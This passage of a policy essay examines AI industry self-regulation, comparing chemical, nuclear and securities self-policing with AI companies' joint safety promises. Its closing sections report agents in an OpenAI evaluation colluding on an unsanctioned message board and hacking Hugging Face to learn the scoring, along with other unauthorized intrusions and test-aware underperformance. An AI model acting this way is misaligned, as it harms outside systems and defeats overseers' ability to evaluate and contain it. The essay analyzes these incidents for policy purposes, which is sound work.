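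Similar positions are weaker evidence of capture than identical text. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares, article by article, the Commission's proposals to loosen its digital laws, including the AI Act, with the positions of technology companies. Many companies and some governments wanted simpler rules, so a match between a proposal and a company's position does not show who persuaded the Commission.

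*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and reports 249 cases in 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common types were narratives, such as "regulation stifles innovation", and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing laws.

The study is a useful catalog of tactics, but most of what it counts is not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. An executive's statement that regulation stifles innovation fits a pattern whether or not it influences any official. The total also depends on what journalists chose to cover, and the study did not search for cases in which companies lobbied and lost.

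### What would be lost without the firms

Officials who exclude developers lose access to knowledge that exists only inside the companies, and may write rules that nobody can follow or that target outdated risks. Wei and colleagues say that industry participation is essential and can improve policy. One former congressional staffer described testimony from a cryptocurrency exchange as a mix of helpful information and points that served the company. Officials without their own expertise can't easily tell the two apart.

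Firms can also commit to more than the law requires, as AI developers did in their frameworks before SB 53 and Dutch insurers did in their code before the AI Act. The public benefits if firms keep these commitments, whatever their motives.

Companies also disagree, which limits what any one of them can obtain. The dispute over copyright in the EU code set AI developers against publishers and writers. Firms that build AI into their own products often want the original developer to carry more of the legal responsibility, while the developer wants those firms to carry more. A committee with both kinds of firm is less prone to capture than one with only developers, although neither side has much reason to defend people who aren't represented on it.

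### Which remedies work

A public majority on the board, as at FINRA, is the most familiar remedy for capture. It should help when industry and public directors disagree and the public directors know enough to notice the disagreement. But no study seems to have isolated its effect on the strictness of an association's rules. Much depends on who chooses the public directors and whether they have their own staff, since a director who relies on the members' experts for information may vote with the members.

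The evidence on neutral funding is no better. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for academics, think tanks and the organizations that audit AI, but they call their proposals preliminary and did not test them. A mandatory levy on firms would stop a member from threatening to withdraw its money over an unwelcome rule, but it would not replace the technical knowledge that members' staff now provide.

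Researchers know more about published comments. According to Tran and colleagues' review of earlier work, US agencies respond to what comments say, and well-resourced businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Another study in their review, of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cite comments to reject them and to build a record that will stand up in court. Opening a draft to comments therefore lets outsiders respond to it but doesn't give them equal influence over the final rule.

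Publication also makes capture easier to prove or disprove. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper published in Germany's lobby register, warned that the code risked imposing "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". With enough papers like this, researchers could compare what each side requested with what it got. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would restrain industry, and one expected disclosing lobbyists' meetings to help only slightly.

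The EU already funds four organizations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standards-setting. They can join the discussions but cannot vote, and their funding is often insufficient. One participant from a non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference in the working groups, but nobody appears to have compared drafts written with and without them.

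Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model gives a reason to expect some benefit from such funding. In the earlier example, a campaign cost $25 million, so firms could avoid a law with a code that prevented $36 million of harm. If public money cut the campaigners' cost to $10 million, the code would have to prevent $51 million of harm to avoid the law. Firms would have to offer this stronger code even if the campaigners never used the money.

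A more drastic remedy is to take the drafting away from industry bodies. Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, propose that the Commission preside over standards on politically contested digital products, in the form of "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Commission would be easier for elected politicians to hold to account than a private committee. But it would still need technical advice, and in the data center case its officials copied a company's text.

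## What happened when other industries policed themselves

Even a well-written code achieves little if firms ignore it. AI developers began making joint promises only in 2023, but chemical companies, nuclear utilities and stockbrokers have policed themselves for decades, and outsiders have examined the results.

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a program called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

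The program had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices for companies to follow but set no targets for results. The code on pollution, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but never had.

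In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They used data from the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their releases of listed chemicals, for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large companies that owned about a third of the facilities.

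King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, because a simple count of pounds released would have been misleading. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in each line of business and each year, and scored every plant by how far its pollution was above or below that estimate.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the program. Members improved more slowly than non-members, and no faster than they had before the program existed. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but the faster decline after 1990 came from companies outside the program.

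King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. A heavy polluter has the most to gain from looking like everyone else, and after an accident it can point to its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. If nobody checks, it can get this protection without doing what the program requires. Embarrassment in front of other executives, new values and shared technical advice were not enough to control pollution, though the program's supporters had expected them to be.

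The evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' emissions cuts is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them. When King and Lenox controlled for all fixed differences between firms, the difference in pace between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more completely at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were relative to non-members.

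### Fewer accidents, but no less pollution

Companies choose whether to join such a program, so members may differ from non-members in ways that affect their pollution. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, but would not directly make Dow clean up a plant in Louisiana. If pollution in Louisiana still changes with Dow's likelihood of membership, the program is probably the cause.

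Their final estimate, from 2013, covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and was less favorable to the program than the earlier study's. Plants owned by member companies raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants owned by non-members. That difference equals about four years of reductions at the average plant, where pollution was falling by 4% a year.

The same researchers found the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership in the program prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which compares plants with similar observable traits, put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but both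 methods found a reduction, and even the smaller figure implies savings of $180 million a year.

The difference is probably because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so managers have reason to follow good safety advice even if nobody checks, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbors. By the same logic, AI developers have more reason to follow shared advice on protecting their model weights, whose theft would hurt them, than on preventing misuse that would hurt other people.

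The chemical industry eventually accepted outside checks. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to Lenox's criticism by saying that it had replaced the old codes with "a modernized management system" and that third parties would verify a new security program. From 2005, every member of Responsible Care needed outside certification. King and Lenox had hoped that such a change would finally make the program work.

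Certification by outside auditors seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), a study of 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Still, these results are discouraging for anyone who expects outside auditors to make a weak code effective. One plausible explanation is that auditors certified a company's management system, and a company can have excellent procedures without polluting less.

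### Nuclear power: inspectors, grades and a shared insurer

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but over the following years utilities canceled nearly 100 planned or partly built nuclear plants. Later in 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A presidential commission on the accident had urged utilities to set and police their own standards of excellence. The utilities also hoped to avoid stricter government regulation, according to Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a study for a federal commission on nuclear policy.

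Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives the fullest account of INPO's first 15 years. The title refers to the utilities' position after the accident, when each depended on the conduct of the worst among them. Before the accident, Rees writes, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill considered the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a model for offshore drilling and described how it worked. INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing up and reviewing the findings. On site, they watched operators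 handle simulated emergencies and examined how managers had responded to earlier problems. INPO avoided writing its reports as checklists because it thought they would encourage people to tick boxes.

INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO named only the sites with a 1.

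Sites with better grades also pay lower insurance premiums. Utilities insure their plants against damage and lost production through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own together, whose representatives may read the grades at INPO's office but may not take copies. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, which none had tried to do by 2011, and would probably lose its cover.

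INPO could not legally close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, could. The two met four times a year, and INPO told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. The best-known case is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sharper letters when the owner, Philadelphia Electric, failed to satisfy it. INPO's concerns led the NRC to order a shutdown. The company then proposed a restart plan. INPO convened a panel of industry executives, which condemned the plan so harshly that several of the company's top managers lost their jobs in 1988.

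INPO kept its reports from the public. At first it sent them to every utility, but later it sent each report only to the company concerned, so that staff would talk more openly with inspectors. In 1985 a review led by a former utility chairman recommended publishing the names of the best plants and those needing special attention, which was the only one of its recommendations the industry refused. INPO also spent nine years fighting the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in court over access to its documents. Rees could study them because the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that runs nuclear plants, had to release its copies under freedom of information law. Stoneturn Consultants argued that publication would make INPO more powerful, since a poor grade would then embarrass a company in front of its customers too.

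### Did INPO make the plants safer?

INPO's chief executive gave the Deepwater Horizon commission some impressive figures in 2010.

| Measure for a typical US plant | Early 1980s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum possible output produced | 63% | Above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per year | 7 | 0 |
| Workers' collective radiation exposure | About six times the later level | One-sixth of the earlier level |

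Nobody can say how much of this improvement INPO caused. The NRC tightened its own oversight after Three Mile Island, and utilities hired many managers from the nuclear Navy, which had a strong safety tradition. Some plants improved after a new owner took over, as Pilgrim in Massachusetts did under Entergy. Every utility joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with nonmembers as they can in the chemical industry.

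The utilities also had a commercial reason to follow INPO's advice. A rise in output from 63% to 91% of the maximum means 44% more electricity from the same reactor, and every emergency shutdown reduces sales. Much of the advice therefore paid for itself. This helps explain INPO's success, but it also means that success would be harder to repeat in an industry where safety measures mostly reduce revenue.

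Inspections did not prevent every serious lapse. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Later reviews concluded that the plant and the NRC could have prevented the damage by following established procedures.

Critics also worried about INPO's effect on the regulator. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, questioned whether inspectors paid by the industry could be impartial. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, took its title from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had given in to industry pressure and essentially left the industry to regulate itself. POGO was campaigning against the NRC and chose its quotations accordingly, but there is a real danger that a government that trusts a private inspectorate will let its own inspectors'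 skills decline. The private body would then lose the threat of government enforcement that makes companies obey it.

### Securities: dealers who policed themselves

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, had the legal powers that the chemical association lacked. It also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where competing dealers called market makers offered to buy a stock at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The difference, known as the spread, is a cost to investors.

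Dealers then quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. For many stocks they used only the even eighths, which kept the spread between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Suppose investors could sell a share for $20 at best and buy one for $20.25. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250. If one dealer lowered its selling price to $20.125, the loss would fall to $125, and that dealer should win more business. But dealers who narrowed the spread got phone calls complaining about it, and other dealers sometimes refused to trade with them.

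The SEC published a report in 1996 that set out what NASD had known about this practice:

- June 1990: NASD's trading committee discussed the convention, which one member called an "ethic", and decided that a traders' trade association should deal with it.
- June 1992: a senior executive described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure in a memo to NASD's management, and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices. NASD opened no investigation.
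- August 1993: *Forbes* reported on the telephone calls. The same executive told colleagues, "I believe this to be true."
- May 1994: the press reported a study by two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, who had noticed the missing prices in trading data and suspected tacit collusion. NASD denied the problem in public and paid for research to discredit the study.

NASD also enforced other rules weakly. Between February and December 1994, dealers reported at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades late, compared with 0.09% on the New York Stock Exchange. Late reports hid large trades from other investors, and some traders admitted to reporting late on purpose.

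The SEC traced these failures largely to the influence of the market makers. NASD's by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority on its board. Committees of members decided whether NASD's staff could bring a disciplinary case, and then judged it. NASD also had its own commercial interest. It treated wide spreads mainly as a competitive disadvantage against the New York exchange, when it should have investigated them as a possible violation.

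The SEC's investigation lasted more than 18 months and, according to the SEC's appendix, drew on thousands of hours of taped telephone calls. NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings and committed $100 million to better surveillance and more staff. It had already begun to reorganize on the advice of a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman. One new subsidiary, NASD Regulation, took over the policing of brokers, and another ran the Nasdaq market. Half the directors of each came from outside the industry, and outsiders gained a majority on the parent's board. The Spokesman-Review reported that Mary Schapiro, a former SEC commissioner, took charge of regulation.

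Both subsidiaries still had the same parent. Nine years later the SEC published another critical report on the oversight of Nasdaq. According to Investment Executive, it concerned a firm accused of making sham trades to collect rebates from the market, and the SEC reminded self-regulators that investors expect them to "take all steps necessary" to protect a market's integrity. NASD sold the last of its Nasdaq shares in 2006, a year before it became part of FINRA.

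### Five conditions, and how many frontier AI meets

Three cases cannot prove which features make self-policing work, but five differences between them seem important.

| Condition | Chemicals, before 2005 | Nuclear power | Securities, before 1996 | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident or misconduct harms all | Partly | Yes | No, dealers profited together | Partly |
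| Others can measure performance | Yes, for pollution | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| The body can punish members | Only by expulsion, never used | Yes, through grades, insurance and the regulator | Yes, but members controlled the process | No |
| A public regulator stands behind the body | No | Yes | Yes, but it acted late | Partly |
| Firms cannot stay outside | No | Yes, in practice | Yes | No |

NASD could measure and punish its members' conduct, and members could not leave. It still failed, because wide spreads made money for all the dealers at their customers' expense. Nasdaq dealers put strong pressure on one another, but they directed it at colleagues who offered better prices. Nuclear executives pressured careless colleagues because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. So self-regulation does not always fail when the industry runs the board. INPO's directors were also utility executives,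 but according to Rees they rarely overruled its staff.

One AI developer's failure only sometimes hurts the others. A disaster involving one company's model would probably bring stricter laws for all of them, but smaller failures mainly hurt the company responsible and may help its rivals. June's export order on Claude Fable 5 covered only Anthropic's models, so customers could turn to its competitors. Nuclear utilities also pay for one another's accidents through their insurer, an arrangement AI developers lack, although one proposal would create a mutual insurer for them. AI developers also share some interests that conflict with the public's, such as keeping the legal definition of a reportable incident narrow.

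Measurement is harder for AI than in any of the older industries. Christie and Schultz could find the missing prices in ordinary market data, and King and Lenox could use the emissions reports that factories had to file. Outsiders can test released AI models and compare the results with what developers publish. But companies use different benchmarks, a model may recognize a test and perform below its real ability, and there is no equivalent of the emissions inventory for dangerous behavior by unreleased models. Large accidents are also too rare to show whether one developer is safer than another. Outsiders can more easily check procedures, such as whether a company ran a promised test before release, but certification in the chemical industry suggests that good procedures may not produce good results.

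The Frontier Model Forum clearly fails the test of punishment. It could copy part of INPO's method without new legal powers by having outside experts grade each member's safety work and reading the grades aloud to the six chief executives. The grades would have less force than INPO's, because no insurer would raise a member's premium over a poor one.

The European Commission and California can already enforce their laws against frontier developers, but no regulator backs the Forum the way the NRC backed INPO. Peach Bottom's owner knew that INPO's complaints would reach an agency that could close the plant. The Forum wants to keep information sharing separate from reporting to the government. That separation may encourage members to be open with one another, but it also removes the main reason for a stubborn member to listen.

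Developers can also stay outside the Forum, as xAI has, and a member that disliked its rules could leave and keep selling the same models. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill describes how voluntary supervision failed in banking. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. Four years later, after firms such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the risk of falling house prices, the SEC's chairman ended the program and called it "fundamentally flawed".

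Competition would make it hard for AI developers to copy INPO's inspections, even if they wanted to. Regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so they risked little by letting one another's engineers inspect their plants. The commission expected more resistance from oil companies, which have more trade secrets. AI developers would have to show their unreleased models to rivals' staff. An AI inspectorate could avoid this by using only its own employees and paying them industry salaries, as INPO did with its permanent staff, but that would be expensive. INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, while the Forum's operating revenue in fiscal 2025 was $3 million.

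## Whether AI companies keep the promises they make together

Leading AI developers have made joint safety promises since July 2023. The promises carry no penalties of their own, and they can fail in three ways. A promise may be so vague that no conduct would clearly break it. A company may break a clear promise where outsiders can't see it, for example by skipping a test. Or the breach may be public but have no consequences for the company.

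These failures compound one another, because a company only pays for a broken promise if it escapes none of them:

expected penalty = chance that the conduct counts as a breach × chance that outsiders find out × chance that a penalty follows × size of the penalty.

Suppose a company can save $50 million by skipping safety work it has promised, and the three chances are 50%, 20% and 50%. Together they give a 5% chance of a penalty, so the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to make skipping the work unprofitable. If the company had to publish proof of the work, outsiders would be certain to notice if it was missing. That would raise the 20% to 100%, and a penalty above $200 million would be enough. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below both amounts. Companies may still keep some promises that would be cheaper to break, because they care about their reputations and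 many managers believe in the promises they make.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers by having people attack them, protect model weights, and report publicly on what their models could do. The commitments were meant to last until laws covered the same matters.

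Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and gave a company one point for each indicator they could show it met. They accepted only evidence the company itself published by December 31, 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The results for individual promises varied even more.

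| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 of 16 companies |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average, with eight companies at zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% on average, with 11 companies at zero |
| Test for every listed type of risk | 2 of 16 companies |
| Share information with governments | 2 of 16 companies |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 companies |
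| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 companies |

A low score can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without saying so. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish anything, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret. The 17% for model weights is therefore weak evidence of poor security, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each described two of the three measures without apparent harm. The eight companies that scored zero for rewards, however, probably had no proper scheme, because a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports.

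Other promises were too vague to break. For example, the companies committed "generally" to protecting children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The two people who scored the companies initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, partly because the wording was unclear. Companies that made no audio or video models also got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and video, which was worth four of the 30 points.

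The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. Companies earned one point largely by belonging to the Forum, but that point is worth only about 3% of the total, so it explains little of the difference. The Forum's members were also all among the first seven signatories, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited the early signatories' businesses better. The Forum seems to have attracted companies that already published more about safety, whereas in the chemical industry the heavier polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care. The high scores of the Forum's members therefore do not show that membership improved them.

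The study also does not show how much the commitments changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before July 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a promise, stating what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

### Promises made in Seoul and in China

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Under this more precise promise, each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and define thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

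By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted 12 companies with published policies, all of them among the 20 Seoul signatories. Only eight signatories, or 40%, had a policy that said when the company would halt development, which was the most demanding part of what they had promised.

xAI published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit and said it would finish a revised version within three months. It missed that date, as The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out, and published the new version in August 2025. Anyone with a calendar could see the breach, but xAI suffered nothing worse than some bad press.

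Google's case was less clear. In March 2025 it opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public, and it took about three weeks to publish a first document on the model's safety. That August, 60 members of the UK Parliament accused it of breaking its Seoul promise to be transparent. Google had called the March release "experimental" and replied that it was honoring its commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for safety reports, so its wording does not settle whether Google broke the promise.

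The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades companies on their general safety practices. In its December 2025 index, no company got an overall grade above C+, but the institute judges companies against its own idea of good practice, which is stricter than anything they signed.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body led by a research institute under the industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, and be more transparent. None of the 17 was among the 12 companies whose frameworks METR compared a year later. Zhipu AI had also signed the Seoul commitments, so it had promised transparency twice. Chinese developers may still face stricter control than these promises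 suggest, because the government requires security assessments of many AI services before their public release.

### How a developer can rewrite its own promise

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by revising it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer made this promise unconditionally. The new version separates the steps Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks all developers should take.

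Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while the others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. OpenAI's clause about rivals with weaker protection rests on similar reasoning. The argument is serious, but a joint promise is supposed to solve this problem. Every company that signed the Seoul commitments had agreed not to develop models whose risks it could not control. Less than two years after the summit, Anthropic, one of the most safety-minded signatories, was evidently not counting on the others to stop.

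The Seoul text did little to prevent such changes, because each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them. Anthropic at least announced the new version and gave its reasons. An outsider who only checks whether a company follows its current policy would find no breach.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a new joint promise at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

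The accord has four layers, which the Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also ensures that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
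2. An internal team. Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator. It independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. A committee of independent board members. It receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Banks organize risk management in much the same way. The first layer also covers models in training, whereas the 2023 commitments mostly concerned safety before public release. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the wording on hacking with recent incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

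When the companies signed, the accord had no deadlines, no qualifications for auditors, no duty to publish the auditors' findings and no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories conceded that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, according to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members.

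The first deadlines were set on December 3, when the companies met members of the administration's AI task force. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

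| Layer | Could a company clearly break the promise? | Would outsiders know? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Hardly, since nobody has defined "robust" controls | Probably only after an incident or a leak |
| Internal team | Yes, if it has no team by December 31 | Only if the company describes the team |
| Outside auditor | Yes, if it has hired none by December 31 | About the hiring, probably; about the findings, only if someone publishes them |
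| Board committee | Hardly, since it only has to "aim" to meet by January 31 | Only if the company announces the meeting |

The dates make it possible to check two of the promises, which is progress for two months' work. But they only help establish whether a company has hired an auditor, not whether the audit is good. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If the company plans to monitor one training run in ten, the auditor can truthfully report that the control works even though the other nine are not monitored. Certification in the chemical industry had a similar weakness. Auditors looked at management systems, and emissions did not measurably fall.

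The standards and the first board review are also due on the same day in January, so a committee could meet before the company has any standards to comply with. An auditor hired at the end of December would have had at most a month before that date. Directors may also be more independent at some companies than at others. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who displease him.

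The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, which is also the Forum's job. Four of the Forum's six members signed the accord, all except Amazon and Microsoft. Nvidia and xAI also signed, though they are not Forum members. If the two groups recommend different tests, a company could choose the less demanding set.

The public can read the accord, but in August the White House decided not to publish its framework for testing frontier models before release, as Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported. Only companies that chose to take part would learn the details. Some secrecy about tests for dangerous abilities is sensible, but outsiders cannot notice a broken promise if they don't know who the participants are or what they agreed to.

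### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a serious failure at the company that had scored best on the 2023 commitments. The score was based on what OpenAI had published about its practices up to the end of 2024, and it was a poor predictor of how well the company would contain its agents 18 months later.

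One of the five points OpenAI had missed was for empowering its trust and safety teams. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The missed point and the disregarded warnings may be unrelated, since the missed point only meant that Wang and colleagues had found too little public evidence. Still, a duty to show how safety staff could stop a risky test would have been more useful here than another report on what the models could do.

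The public learned about the incident in stages. OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to a benchmark. The following week, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). By August 6, OpenAI had also described how its agents coordinated (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

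OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for a combined six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This differs from OpenAI's first explanation, and it matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive.

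The investigation was valuable, but it depended on OpenAI's consent. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report, OpenAI set the period in scope, July 7 to 13. The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. One commenter on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation after demanding very restrictive terms of access. The commenter wanted powers closer to those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes without needing the airline's permission.

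No joint promise seems to have made much difference. The 2023 commitments were mainly about products, and these agents were part of an internal test. The Seoul commitments covered the whole life of a model but let OpenAI set its own thresholds. No association appears to have publicly helped investigate the incident or punish OpenAI, though the Forum's members may have exchanged warnings privately under their information-sharing agreement. The Forum had asked in May for narrow legal definitions of a reportable incident, but a break-in at another company would probably meet even a narrow one.

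The consequences came from state governments instead. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an investigation after the attack. On November 16, Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

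The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It describes a cyberattack as "entirely foreseeable" and one of at least 80 cyber incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations. The state also accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). In American law, a public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or safety. States have made public nuisance claims against makers of lead paint and opioids.

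The accusation that OpenAI misled the public depends on what it said about safety, so a company that had promised less would have been harder to accuse. The nuisance claim does not depend on any promise.

California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Such an order could be much more specific than the accord, and OpenAI could not rewrite it. But it would bind only OpenAI, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

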